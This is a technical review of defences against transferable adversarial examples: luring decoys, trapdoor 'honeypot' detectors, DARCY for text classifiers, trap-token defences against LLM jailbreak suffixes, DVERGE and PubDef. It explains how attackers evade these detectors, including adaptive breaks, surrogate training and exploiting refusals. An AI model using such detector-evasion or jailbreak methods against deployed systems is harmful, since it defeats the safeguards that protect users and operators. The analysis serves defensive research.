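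The defender therefore can't publish T or put it on a device that an attacker might take apart. This restriction matters because embedded systems are one of the settings that motivate the work, according to the slides. Bernhard and Moëllic know about the danger, since they co-wrote a 2021 review of threats to the confidentiality of embedded neural networks. The slides list a version of the defence against attackers with full or partial knowledge of the model as future work.

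Preventing attackers from querying M may be just as hard, because a model that does useful work usually has visible effects. If a camera opens a gate for some vehicles and not for others, anyone who drives up to it learns something about M's answer. A decision-based attack could use those answers, but it would need many of them, and each trip to the gate is slow and conspicuous.

### Ignoring the decoy

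An attacker who can't reach M can ignore T's gradients and train a surrogate on ordinary pictures. The decoy can't interfere with this, because M didn't change when the defender trained P.

An attacker who knows about the decoy could do better by avoiding it. The Stack control gives some idea of how much better, because an attacker with similar data could train something like it. On SVHN at 0.08, attacks made on Stack left M's accuracy 45 points lower than attacks made on the luring model did, and on CIFAR-10 they left it six points lower. This comparison may somewhat overstate the attacker's advantage, because Stack's retraining may have started from M's own weights, which an outsider would not have. Even so, the luring results only measure attacks made on the decoy, and M's accuracy against a better-informed attacker could be much lower.

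T can even help such an attacker, because prediction neutrality makes it a good source of labels. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine other defences against an attack that exploits this kind of access:

1. The attacker collects some of the pictures used to train the defended model and asks the defence to label them.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on those labels.
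3. The attacker makes a new copy of each picture by moving it a short distance along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and asks the defence to label the copies too.
4. After several rounds of training and copying, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the surrogate and submits them to the defence.

Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. One of the seven, ComDefend, places an autoencoder in front of an unchanged classifier, much as the luring defence places P in front of M. On CIFAR-10 it performed about as well as an undefended network. *Back in Black* (2021) describes this attack as effective against undefended networks and various defences.

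Nobody seems to have tried the attack on a luring model, and the third step might need changing. T's labels for ordinary pictures are mostly the same as M's, so a surrogate trained on them would learn to imitate M. The shifted copies are no longer ordinary pictures, so training on T's labels for them could give the surrogate the weaknesses that P adds. The attacker could avoid this by skipping the third step. A little adversarial training of the surrogate might also help, since Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust surrogates produce much better attacks on standard models.

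### What refusals reveal

The detector may also give the attacker some of the access to M that the defence depends on preventing, because every response now depends on M as well as T. The system answers only when M and T agree, so the attacker learns M's label from each answer and learns from each refusal that M and T disagree about that picture.

A decision-based attack can use this without changing its basic method. If the attacker is moving a picture of a ship towards a certain cat, they keep a step only if the system still answers "ship", and treat a refusal as a failed step. The final picture will therefore fool both models, but the attack can't guarantee that it will be close enough to the cat to stay within the budget.

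*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* treats query-based attacks as too demanding to be practical. That was becoming less true by the time its final version appeared. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021) report that the number of queries needed had fallen from millions to less than a thousand within a couple of years, especially for attacks that use the model's top probabilities. A system that returned only labels and refusals would reveal less per query, and the defender could also limit how many pictures each user may submit.

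Some evidence suggests that refusals help the defender. Of the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested, the two that can refuse to answer gave the largest gains on CIFAR-10. One of them, Buffer Zones, resembles the luring detector. It runs several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation of the picture, and refuses unless they all agree. Under the strongest attack, the version called BUZz-8 correctly classified or refused 66.7 percentage points more of the adversarial examples than an undefended network did, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 17 points lower.

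Mahmood and colleagues suggest that refusals work partly by withholding labels, since their attacker discards any picture the defence refuses to label. They leave open whether an attacker could learn something from the refused pictures. Withheld labels can't be the whole explanation, because the same two defences also came out ahead on CIFAR-10 when the attacker made no queries and trained on the original labels. Their advantage in that test must have come from refusing the finished adversarial examples, from other differences between the defences and the surrogate, or from both.

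These results don't settle how much information the luring detector leaks. Mahmood and colleagues excluded attacks that rely only on queries because, they argued, even a little randomness in the defence can defeat them. The luring defence has no randomness unless the defender adds some. Another important difference is that Buffer Zones uses separately trained networks as its classifiers, whereas the luring detector uses M twice and relies on P to make the two classifiers differ. A direct test would run a decision-based attack on the complete detector and report how many queries it takes to find an accepted wrong answer within the budget.

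### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, independent evaluation or extension of the luring defence. Bernhard and colleagues have not followed it up either, judging by Bernhard's list of publications. The 2020 results therefore remain the only direct evidence, and they don't include any attack in which the attacker trained a separate surrogate to get around the decoy.

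Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) propose another defence against transferred examples in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*. They train a model to guess at random on ordinary pictures and to answer correctly when a fixed pattern, the trigger, is added. They found that such a model has some resistance to transferred examples, and that optimising the trigger together with the model increases it. The method changes the deployed model itself, so it does not depend on the attacker using a decoy.

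## Can weaknesses planted in a model expose an attack?

The luring defence is meant to make attacks fail on a hidden model, whereas a trapdoor defence lets attacks fool the model but is meant to make them easy to recognise. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) train an artificial weakness into a classifier, expecting attackers to find it before a natural one. The defender knows how the network responds to attacks that exploit this weakness and can reject any input that produces a similar response. Computer security specialists have long used the same idea in honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders.

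### Planting a trapdoor and recognising its use

The defender chooses which labels to protect, either one or all of them. For each protected label t, the method has four steps:

1. Make a trigger pattern. To protect a single label, Shan and colleagues use a 6-by-6 square of random noise in the bottom right corner of the picture. To protect every label, they give each one its own set of five 3-by-3 squares scattered over the picture.
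2. Blend the pattern faintly into randomly chosen training pictures from other classes, label these pictures t, and train the model on them along with the ordinary pictures.
3. Run many pictures containing the pattern through the trained model and average the activations (the outputs of the units) in the layer just before the final classification. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
4. Whenever the model later gives an input the label t, compare the input's activations with the signature for t, and flag the input if they are too similar.

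The blending replaces each affected number x in the picture with (1 − κ)x + κδ, where δ is the noise value and κ is usually 0.1. A pixel value of 100 and a noise value of 250 would give 115. Training then minimises

$$\ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda\,\ell(t, F(x+\Delta_t))$$

where F is the model, y the correct label and x + Δ_t the picture with the pattern blended in. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures, the second teaches it the trapdoor, and λ sets the balance between them.

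The detector flags an input x if

$$\cos\left(g(x), S_t\right) > \varphi_t, \qquad S_t = \mathbb{E}\left[g(x+\Delta_t)\right]$$

Here g(x) is the list of activations and S_t is the signature. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The defender sets the threshold φ_t by measuring the similarity for ordinary pictures. To accept false alarms on 5% of them, the defender would use the value that the other 95% stay below.

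A toy network with two classes shows how the test works. Suppose the layer has three units, which respond to wheels, fur and the trapdoor for "truck". The score for "truck" is the wheels unit plus the trapdoor unit, and the score for "dog" is the fur unit. The signature is (1, 5, 8).

| Picture | Activations (wheels, fur, trapdoor) | Model's answer | Similarity to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (1, 5, 0) | Dog | 0.54 |
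| Ordinary truck | (5, 1, 0) | Truck | 0.21 |
| Dog, attacked through the trapdoor | (1, 5, 6) | Truck | 0.99 |
| Dog, attacked through a fragile wheel pattern | (6, 5, 0) | Truck | 0.42 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the detector catches the attack that uses the trapdoor (third row) and does not flag ordinary trucks. It misses the attack that uses a natural weakness (fourth row). The defence therefore depends on attackers finding the trapdoor instead of a natural weakness.

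### How a trapdoor differs from a natural non-robust feature

A trapdoor, like a non-robust feature, is a pattern that a classifier has learned to associate with a label and that an attacker can introduce with a small change. In the defender's training set, every picture that contains the trapdoor has the label t, so the trapdoor predicts that label perfectly. Ordinary pictures don't contain it, so by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues it is useful on the altered training data but useless on natural data. Other models have never trained on the pattern, so an attack that relies on it alone should not transfer to them. Because of these last two properties, a trapdoor is more like an adversarial bug that the defender added on purpose than like a non-robust feature.

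Planting a trapdoor helps defenders because they know its signature in the model's activations. Nobody can list all the natural non-robust features of a photograph classifier, let alone record what each one does to the activations. But the trapdoor doesn't remove those natural features. Shan and colleagues report that, with the detector switched off, nearly all their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the trapdoored models, about as often as on the original ones.

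Attackers do not have to reproduce the planted pattern exactly. With κ = 0.1, the pattern can change a pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255, while several of the attacks could change it by at most 8. Those attacks still produced activations close to the signature, so weaker or more widely spread changes must be able to set off the same response.

### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems. Suppose that adding the trapdoor to a picture from any other class makes the model classify it as t with probability at least 1 − μ. By Theorem 1, if an attacked picture's activations have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of the original picture with the trapdoor added, the attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

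Theorem 2 covers an attacker whose pictures come from a different distribution than those the defender used to plant the trapdoor. If the probabilities the two distributions give to every event differ by at most ρ, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05 would guarantee a success rate of at least 92%. Shan and colleagues conclude from this that defenders should plant the trapdoor in a large and varied set of pictures. In their tests on traffic signs, the model failed to learn the trapdoor with fewer than about three trapdoored pictures for every hundred ordinary ones.

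The theorems prove that an input resembling the trapdoor will fool the model. A detector needs the converse, that an input that fools the model will resemble the trapdoor. The input in the last row of the toy table is consistent with both theorems and still gets past the detector. The paper's abstract describes the result as a proof that trapdoors shape attacks in the way the defence requires, but its limitations section includes the caveat that attackers may not always follow the trapdoor.

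The proof also relies on assumptions that the theorems don't state. It assumes that the two lists of activations are nearly equal if their cosine similarity is close to 1, but (1, 5, 8) and (10, 50, 80) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. It also assumes that the small remaining difference doesn't depend on the picture. The case for the defence therefore depends on the experiments.

### Detection when the attacker is unaware

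The threat model assumes the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters but not its training data or the detector. This is more access than the luring defence can tolerate, since that defence fails if the attacker can see the augmented model's parameters. If the detector leaks, the defender is supposed to replace both it and the trapdoors, which means training the model again.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and SPSA, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a set of faces from YouTube videos. The attackers in these tests did not know about the trapdoors. The table gives the results with every label protected and a false-positive rate of 5%.

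| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Attacks detected (worst to best of six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1–100% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6–98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0–100% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8–100% |

At a false-positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. Protecting a single label gave similar results, with detection rates between 93.8% and 100% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

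The trapdoors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point and made training at most 50% longer. The detector has a larger drawback, because it rejects one ordinary picture in twenty. If 10,000 pictures included 100 attacks, it would catch 94 to 100 of them but also reject about 495 ordinary pictures.

A comparison with models without trapdoors confirms that the planted weakness shaped the attacks. In those models, attacked and ordinary pictures were about equally similar to trapdoored pictures. Attacks that aimed for high confidence in the wrong label were no harder to catch, and 97% to 100% of them were detected. An earlier detector based on the geometry of activations caught fewer than 2% of them.

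### Attackers who try to remove the trapdoor

An attacker who suspects a trapdoor could try to build a clean copy of the model, make adversarial examples on the copy, and use them on the original. Shan and colleagues tried several versions of this idea:

- Cutting out little-used units, a standard remedy for planted patterns, reduced the copy's ordinary accuracy by more than 32 points. Fewer than 5% of the attacks made on the copy worked on the original.
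- Training the copy to forget a known trapdoor made attacks hard to detect. On traffic signs, the detector caught only 7.42% of them. But at most 6.7% of these attacks fooled the trapdoored model.
- Attacks made on the original clean model, from before the defender added the trapdoor, worked on the trapdoored model at most 3% of the time.
- A substitute model trained on the trapdoored model's answers picked up the trapdoor too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks made on it.

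Shan and colleagues were surprised by the third result and concluded that the trapdoor changes the model enough to stop attacks from transferring. To support that conclusion, they would also need to report how often the same attacks transfer between two clean models, which they do not. Their transfer rates count only attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label. Such targeted attacks often transfer poorly between ordinary networks, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found on CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks might have transferred much better.

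### Attackers who avoid the trapdoor

The defence failed against attackers who avoided the trapdoor without removing it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, offered to test the defence after a conference accepted the paper, and Shan and colleagues included the results in the final version. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature fooled the basic version undetected nearly 90% of the time. A second attack that did not need the signature in advance also broke it.

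Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reported a still clearer failure after two and a half hours' work. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the basic version of the defence detected none of the attacks, which stayed within the original perturbation budget. The detector's AUC (area under the curve) fell to 0.02, meaning that it rated a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one in only 2% of comparisons, whereas guessing would give 50%. The defence's own evaluation had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack, which was allowed much larger changes.

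The general reason, shown in the last row of the toy table, is that the model still has natural weaknesses, and some of the inputs that exploit them do not resemble the trapdoor. Ordinary attacks end up at the trapdoor because it is the easiest way to change the model's answer, but an attacker with a reason to avoid it can look for those inputs instead.

Keeping the signature secret does not solve this problem. The defence works only if ordinary attacks produce activations close to the signature, so an attacker can run those attacks to estimate the signature. A trapdoor that attracts attacks more effectively also makes its signature easier to estimate. Carlini found that the defence also failed when the signature was secret.

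### Did randomness repair the defence?

Shan and colleagues responded with two changes. First, the detector compares only a random sample of the network's units, drawn from several layers, and the defender can change the sample at any time. Second, the defender can plant several trapdoors for each label. On MNIST, sampling 5% of the units cut the success rate of the attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. Extra trapdoors made little difference to this attacker, who knew how many there were. Combining the two changes brought the other attack's success rate below 40%. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary, and Carlini's paper does not evaluate the amended defence.

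Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, retested the trapdoor defence on CIFAR-10, using its released code and trained models. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, which the original threat model rules out. Their text reports a success rate above 99.9% "even at a 50% false positive rate", but their table lists 100% success at a 5% false-positive rate and 92% or 93% at a 50% rate, depending on the budget. The figure in the text probably belongs to the 5% setting. The lower figure is still a decisive failure, since a detector with a 50% false-positive rate rejects half of all ordinary pictures. The researchers who built the defence confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detector.

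The tested version seems to have included some of the added randomness. Bryniarski and colleagues say the detector ignores a random sample of activations, both when it creates the signature and when it checks an input. They do not say how large the sample was or whether it changed between inputs. They also describe "5 sets" of squares for each label, which could mean five trapdoors but more likely means the standard trapdoor made of five squares. Their result is therefore probably evidence against a stronger defence than the 2020 baseline, but they may not have tested the strongest combination, with 5% of the units, a changing sample and several trapdoors.

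*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* gives a more basic reason to doubt that sampling can rescue the method. He, Zhu and colleagues evaded several configurations and variants of the defence with adversarial examples whose activations could not be told apart from those of genuine pictures in the target class. If that holds for all the activations, it should hold for almost any sample of them too. Sampling is more useful against an attack that keeps the overall similarity low but leaves a clear trace of the trapdoor in some units.

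*Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) describes a related defence that plants many more decoys. It uses a method borrowed from digital watermarking to add many artificial low points to the function that an attacker tries to minimise. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of one standard untargeted attack to 1.9%, compared with 78.5% or more for three earlier defences. The method has the same underlying limitation, because it adds places for an attack to stop but doesn't remove the natural ones.

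### DARCY: trapdoors made of words

Trapdoors might work better if the attacker had fewer alternatives. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) defend text classifiers against universal triggers, short phrases that push almost any text towards a chosen label. On a set of film reviews, a two-word trigger reduced one classifier's accuracy on the attacked class to below 2%.

DARCY plants words instead of noise. For each label, it looks for words that the classifier does not already associate with the other labels. It keeps the words for one label close together in meaning and away from those for other labels. It then adds the chosen words to training texts from other classes, relabels those texts, and trains the classifier on them and the ordinary texts. A separate small network learns to recognise these trapdoors from the output of the classifier's last layer.

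DARCY reached an AUC of 0.99 in most cases against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence, with less than 1% false positives on average. The number of trapdoors mattered more when the attacker varied the standard method, even if the attacker didn't know that trapdoors existed. The next table shows the share of these varied attacks that DARCY detected, for a recurrent network (RNN) and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

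| Dataset | RNN, one trapdoor per label | RNN, five | BERT, one | BERT, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 50.4% | 87.6% | 50.7% | 85.3% |
| Subjectivity | 43.9% | 87.9% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Sentiment Treebank | 39.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 89.4% |
| AG News | 88.4% | 99.8% | 40.7% | 94.0% |

The 88.4% for AG News is misleading because that detector also flagged 80.4% of ordinary texts. With five trapdoors, the false positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 9.3%.

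When each label had only one trapdoor, an attacker who knew about the trapdoors but could not see the detector reduced detection to nearly zero. Detection was about 90% in most cases with more than five trapdoors per label, and above 98% with ten or more. When the attacker also varied the standard method, the defence needed 15 trapdoors per label, or 30 in the hardest tests. Le and colleagues explain that the attack usually finds the same few trapdoors however often it is repeated, so the others stay hidden. This may be why extra trapdoors helped much more here than in the image tests.

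An attacker with access to the detector could sharply reduce detection, regardless of how many trapdoors the model had. Le and colleagues conclude that this access is the key to defeating honeypot defences.

In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later looked for triggers that affect DARCY's detection layer much as ordinary text does. On Movie Reviews, detection for a convolutional network fell from 99.5% under the original attack to 1.7% under theirs, while the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.7%. Detection fell from 100% to 36.1% for the RNN and from 91.7% to 49.8% for BERT, although the detector also flagged 19.6% of ordinary texts for the RNN and 30.5% for BERT. Across Movie Reviews, Subjectivity and Sentiment Treebank, the detector's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.69. Peng and colleagues call their attack black-box, but as they describe it, the attacker uses the detector's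 outputs, so it is closest to the case in which Le and colleagues had already found DARCY weak.

### Honeypots for language models

Attacks on chatbots have revived interest in honeypots. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) adds a second model that gives suspicious users vague, unusable answers and asks follow-up questions meant to reveal their intentions. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses four cooperating agents for a similar job, one of which gives ambiguous replies to slow attackers down. Both systems put the decoy in the conversation rather than in the model's parameters.

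*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses something much closer to a trapdoor. It defends against jailbreak suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make a language model comply. The defender chooses 100 rare tokens (words or pieces of words) as traps and fine-tunes the model so that a search for a suffix drifts towards them. The fine-tuning also makes suffixes that contain a trap less likely to produce a harmful answer. If a jailbreak works anyway, the defender can recognise it by the share of trap tokens in the prompt.

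Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on three older open models, with 100 harmful requests for each combination. Without the defence, 53% of these 1,500 attempts succeeded. With it, 124 succeeded (8.3%), and tracing identified 109 of those, leaving 15 (1%) that succeeded untraced. The defence therefore helped much more by reducing successful jailbreaks than by tracing them. The headline tracing rate of 87.9% also depends heavily on one attack, which accounted for 91 of the 124 successes and was traced every time. Tracing identified only 18 of the 33 successes (55%) from the other four attacks.

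The false alarm rate was at most 0.38% on each set of ordinary texts for two of the models, but reached 6.4% for the third. Accuracy on general tests fell by up to about four points, though one model improved on two of the three tests.

In the adaptive evaluation, as the share of trap tokens known to the attacker rose from 20% to 100%, the share of finished prompts containing a trap fell from 28% to 1%. Tracing had stopped working, as it did in the image classifiers, but no jailbreak succeeded at any level of knowledge. Giving the attacker up to 4,000 search steps did not change that.

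This is a better result than the image trapdoors had, because the defence still protected the model when the attacker avoided the traps. But it covers only one attack on one model, and that attack succeeded on 28% of requests even without the defence. Another of the five attacks succeeded on 94% of requests to the same undefended model, and 5% of its attempts still succeeded untraced under Snare. An adaptive version of that stronger attack would be a harder test.

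Snare's benefit probably comes from both the traps and fine-tuning the model to resist harmful requests. Ordinary training to refuse the same requests does not seem to explain the benefit. Against one of the attacks, such training left the success rate at about 61% on one model and roughly halved it on the other two, while Snare reduced it to 1% or less on all three.

### When the defender moves last

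Trapdoors have also had mixed success against other threats. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct private training data, such as a person's face. *Trap-MID* (2024) reports that the trapdoors of Shan and colleagues do not protect against this. Inversion attacks search for natural-looking pictures instead of small changes to an existing picture, so a patch of noise is poor at misleading them. *Trap-MID* therefore plants triggers that can occur in natural-looking pictures.

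In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker, not the defender, plants the weakness by slipping altered pictures into the training data. The defender adds an extra branch to the network as a decoy. This branch learns easy patterns early in training and is meant to absorb the attacker's pattern before the main branch does.

In the adaptive test, the attacker designed the altered pictures so that the extra branch would be slow to learn them. This worked on the attacker's own copy, where the planted pattern controlled the main branch's answer 99.84% of the time and the extra branch's only 55.59%. But when the defender trained a new model on the same pictures, the extra branch still learned the pattern. The final model was 94.16% accurate on ordinary pictures, and the pattern controlled its answer only 0.01% of the time. The study suggests that the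 attacker's design did not transfer between training runs.

The order of events favours the defender in this case, because the attacker has to commit to the altered pictures before the defender trains the model. Someone attacking a trapdoored classifier, by contrast, can study the finished model for as long as they like before choosing an input.

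## How different must the attacked model be from the deployed one?

A defender could keep attackers from studying the deployed classifier by exposing one model and deploying another. Many attackers have to work on a different model anyway, because they can't access the deployed one. In both cases, the protection depends on how much the two models' weaknesses differ.

### A new random seed or a new design

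The simplest second model is the same network retrained from a different random starting point. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that this helps little. The paper tested CIFAR-10 ensembles of three, five or eight small networks, which average their probabilities to classify a picture, against adversarial examples made on separately trained ensembles of the same kind. Accuracy fell from about 94% to under 10% at an L∞ budget of 0.01, and to zero at 0.03. Eight networks did no better than three. The test was strict, because a picture counted as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 adversarial versions of it.

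Retraining changes a network's adversarial bugs, but ordinary attacks mostly exploit fragile patterns that the retrained network learns again.

A different architecture helps more, at least against simple attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made untargeted examples on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 and tested them on three classifiers with different architectures. At 16/255, ten steps of PGD fooled these classifiers on an average of 6.2% of pictures, while OPS, an attack designed to transfer, fooled them on 71.9%. At 4/255, PGD fooled them on 2.8% and OPS on 14.3%.

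Attackers can also choose among many public models. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, giving 264 transfer attacks. On each of three datasets, the most successful attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero.

### A trapdoored model in public, an ordinary one in private

A defender who chooses the public model can deliberately make it different from the deployed one. In an appendix to *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, Bernhard and colleagues tried this using Shan and colleagues' trapdoors. They trained trapdoored classifiers with the same architectures as their target models M, attacked those classifiers, and fed the resulting images to M.

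The table compares this arrangement with the luring defence. In each cell, the first figure is M's accuracy and the second is the detection accuracy, which also counts pictures that M gets wrong but the public model labels differently.

| Dataset and budget | Trapdoored public model | Luring |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 54%; 94% | 69%; 75% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 27%; 87% | 34%; 45% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 48%; 58% | 81%; 87% |
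| SVHN, 0.08 | 23%; 38% | 48%; 67% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 58%; 77% | 30%; 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 45%; 78% | 16%; 27% |

On CIFAR-10 at 0.03, M is nearly twice as accurate with the trapdoored public model as with luring. On SVHN, luring is better on both measures. Nobody has explained the reversal, and the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

On MNIST, luring keeps the deployed model M more accurate, but the trapdoor makes attacks easier to detect. With the trapdoor and a perturbation size of 0.4, M misclassifies 73% of the pictures but gives the public model's wrong label on only 13%. This is probably because the trapdoor pulls the public model towards one label, while M never learned the trapdoor's pattern and makes some other mistake.

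The comparison lacks an obvious control, which would use a second ordinary copy of M as the public model. The nearest substitute is the Stack control from the luring experiments. At 0.03, M was more accurate under attacks crafted on the trapdoored model than under attacks crafted on Stack, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the trapdoor probably contributes something.

### Why attacks pass in one direction

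Bernhard and colleagues also found that attacks transfer well from M to the trapdoored model but poorly in the other direction. A linear example shows how this can happen. Let M's score for "cat" be x₁, and let the trapdoored model's score be x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ measures the planted pattern. Each model classifies an input as a cat if its score is positive. An ordinary cat has (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0), and the attacker can change the input by an L2 distance of at most 1.1.

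The best attack on M moves the picture to (−0.1, 0). Both scores are −0.1, so both models are wrong. The best attack on the trapdoored model uses most of its budget on the planted pattern and moves the picture to about (0.65, −1.04). The trapdoored model's score drops to −2.5, but M's is 0.65, so M is still right.

The trapdoored model has learned the natural pattern as well as the planted one, so it shares M's weakness and has another of its own. The angle between the two weight vectors is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry comes from the trapdoored model's larger weights, which make it more sensitive overall.

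This finding seems to conflict with the very low transfer that Shan and colleagues reported from a clean model to its trapdoored version. But Shan and colleagues measured targeted attacks, while Bernhard and colleagues used untargeted ones, which probably explains most of the conflict. If so, an attacker who has a clean model and will accept any wrong label is a greater threat to a trapdoored classifier than the targeted figures suggest.

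Because of this asymmetry, a defender with two models should make the trapdoored one public and keep the ordinary one hidden. This protects the hidden model only against attackers who fall for the trapdoor. Those who avoid it will exploit the public model's natural weaknesses, many of which the hidden model probably shares.

An attacker could also benefit from removing the trapdoor. A copy trained to forget the trapdoor was a poor surrogate for the trapdoored original, but the deployed model here has no trapdoor, so such a copy might be a very good surrogate for it. Bernhard and colleagues did not test either kind of informed attacker.

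### A separately built decoy

The luring defence fails if attackers obtain the augmented model's parameters, because that model contains M. A trapdoored public model avoids this problem, and Bernhard and colleagues propose a luring model that would also avoid it. The defender would use the luring loss to train a new classifier, M′, with a different architecture from M, and release M′ to the public. Attackers could then compute M′'s gradients without getting any of M's parameters.

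They have not built such a model, but they argue that it could work because the luring effect partly persisted even when their strongest attacks used the augmented model's exact gradient. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since the augmented model contains M and M′ would not.

The loss would also need to change, because it falls as the gap between logits grows, and the frozen M would no longer limit that gap. A free-standing M′ could lower the loss by multiplying all its logits by ten, without changing its predictions or weaknesses. Capping the logits would prevent this, but the loss still wouldn't stop M′ from learning the same fragile patterns as M.

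Attackers could also ignore M′ and download some other classifier. M is safe from that only if it differs from the models attackers can find.

### Training networks to have different weaknesses

DVERGE was an early attempt to separate networks' non-robust features directly. It trains the members of an ensemble together so that an attack on one is unlikely to fool the others. For each member j, Yang and colleagues take a picture x and an unrelated picture x_s, and look for a slightly altered x_s that produces nearly the same activations as x in one layer of the network:

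$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \left\|f_j^{\,l}(z)-f_j^{\,l}(x)\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here f_j^l gives the activations of member j at layer l, which changes at random from one pass through the data to the next. Every other member i then trains to give the altered picture its original label, y_s:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j\neq i} L\left(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\right)\right]$$

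Suppose x is a ship and x_s is a frog. The altered picture still looks like a frog, but it contains fragile patterns that network j associates with ships. Training the other members to answer "frog" teaches them not to rely on those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues built similar pictures for their non-robust dataset but labelled them "ship", so that a new network would learn the patterns.

Unlike an adversarially trained network, a DVERGE member trains only on attacks against the other members, so it can keep fragile patterns that those members don't use. DVERGE therefore loses much less accuracy on unattacked inputs than adversarial training does, as the results for ensembles of eight networks show. All the attacks have a perturbation budget of 0.03.

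| Training | Ordinary pictures | Attacks from standard ensembles | Attacks from ensembles with the same defence | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

In Yang and colleagues' ensemble of three networks, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under an earlier method for diversifying ensembles. A defender might also build a decoy, then, by training two such networks together, releasing one and hiding the other. But Yang and colleagues measured transfer with ordinary PGD, and attacks tuned for transfer would probably transfer more often.

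The ensemble's accuracy under attack also halved when the attacker trained surrogates with the same defence. DVERGE makes the members of an ensemble differ from one another, but it can't make the ensemble differ from another ensemble trained the same way.

The separation sometimes failed even within one ensemble. In a group of five trained with a larger budget, 79% of the examples made on one member fooled one of the others. CIFAR-10 may contain only a limited number of separate sets of fragile patterns that small networks can use, though Yang and colleagues leave the cause open.

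### Training against public models

PubDef protects a single hidden model against attackers who use only public models. Sitawarin and colleagues assume these attackers can't train their own network or send the hidden model many queries. The defender makes PGD examples on a few public models and trains the hidden model on them and on ordinary pictures. The examples don't depend on the model in training, so the defender can make them once, in advance. For 50 passes through the data, PubDef takes about half as much computation as adversarial training.

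The defender needs only one model. Suppose the defender instead plays a game with four models, each trained against attacks from a different public model, and picks one at random for each picture. If both sides play optimally, accuracy under attack is 73.0%. A single model trained against all four attacks scores between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack.

The next table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures and then under the most successful of the 264 transfer attacks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

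| Dataset | No defence | Best adversarially trained model | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3%; 0% | 85.3%; 68.8% | 96.1%; 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5%; 0% | 68.8%; 32.8% | 76.2%; 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4%; 0% | 63.0%; 36.2% | 78.6%; 63.0% |

PubDef beats adversarial training on both measures, although it trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks. The remaining attacks lowered its accuracy by a further 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points on ImageNet. A combination of DVERGE and adversarial training scored only 59.6% under attack on CIFAR-10. Half of the public models in this test were robust, whereas Yang and colleagues made their main attacks on standard ensembles.

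Sitawarin and colleagues found that the training method of the public models mattered most. They divided the models into four groups: standard, adversarially trained under L∞, adversarially trained under L2, and trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-10, they trained against one model from each group. Leaving out the L2 model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point.

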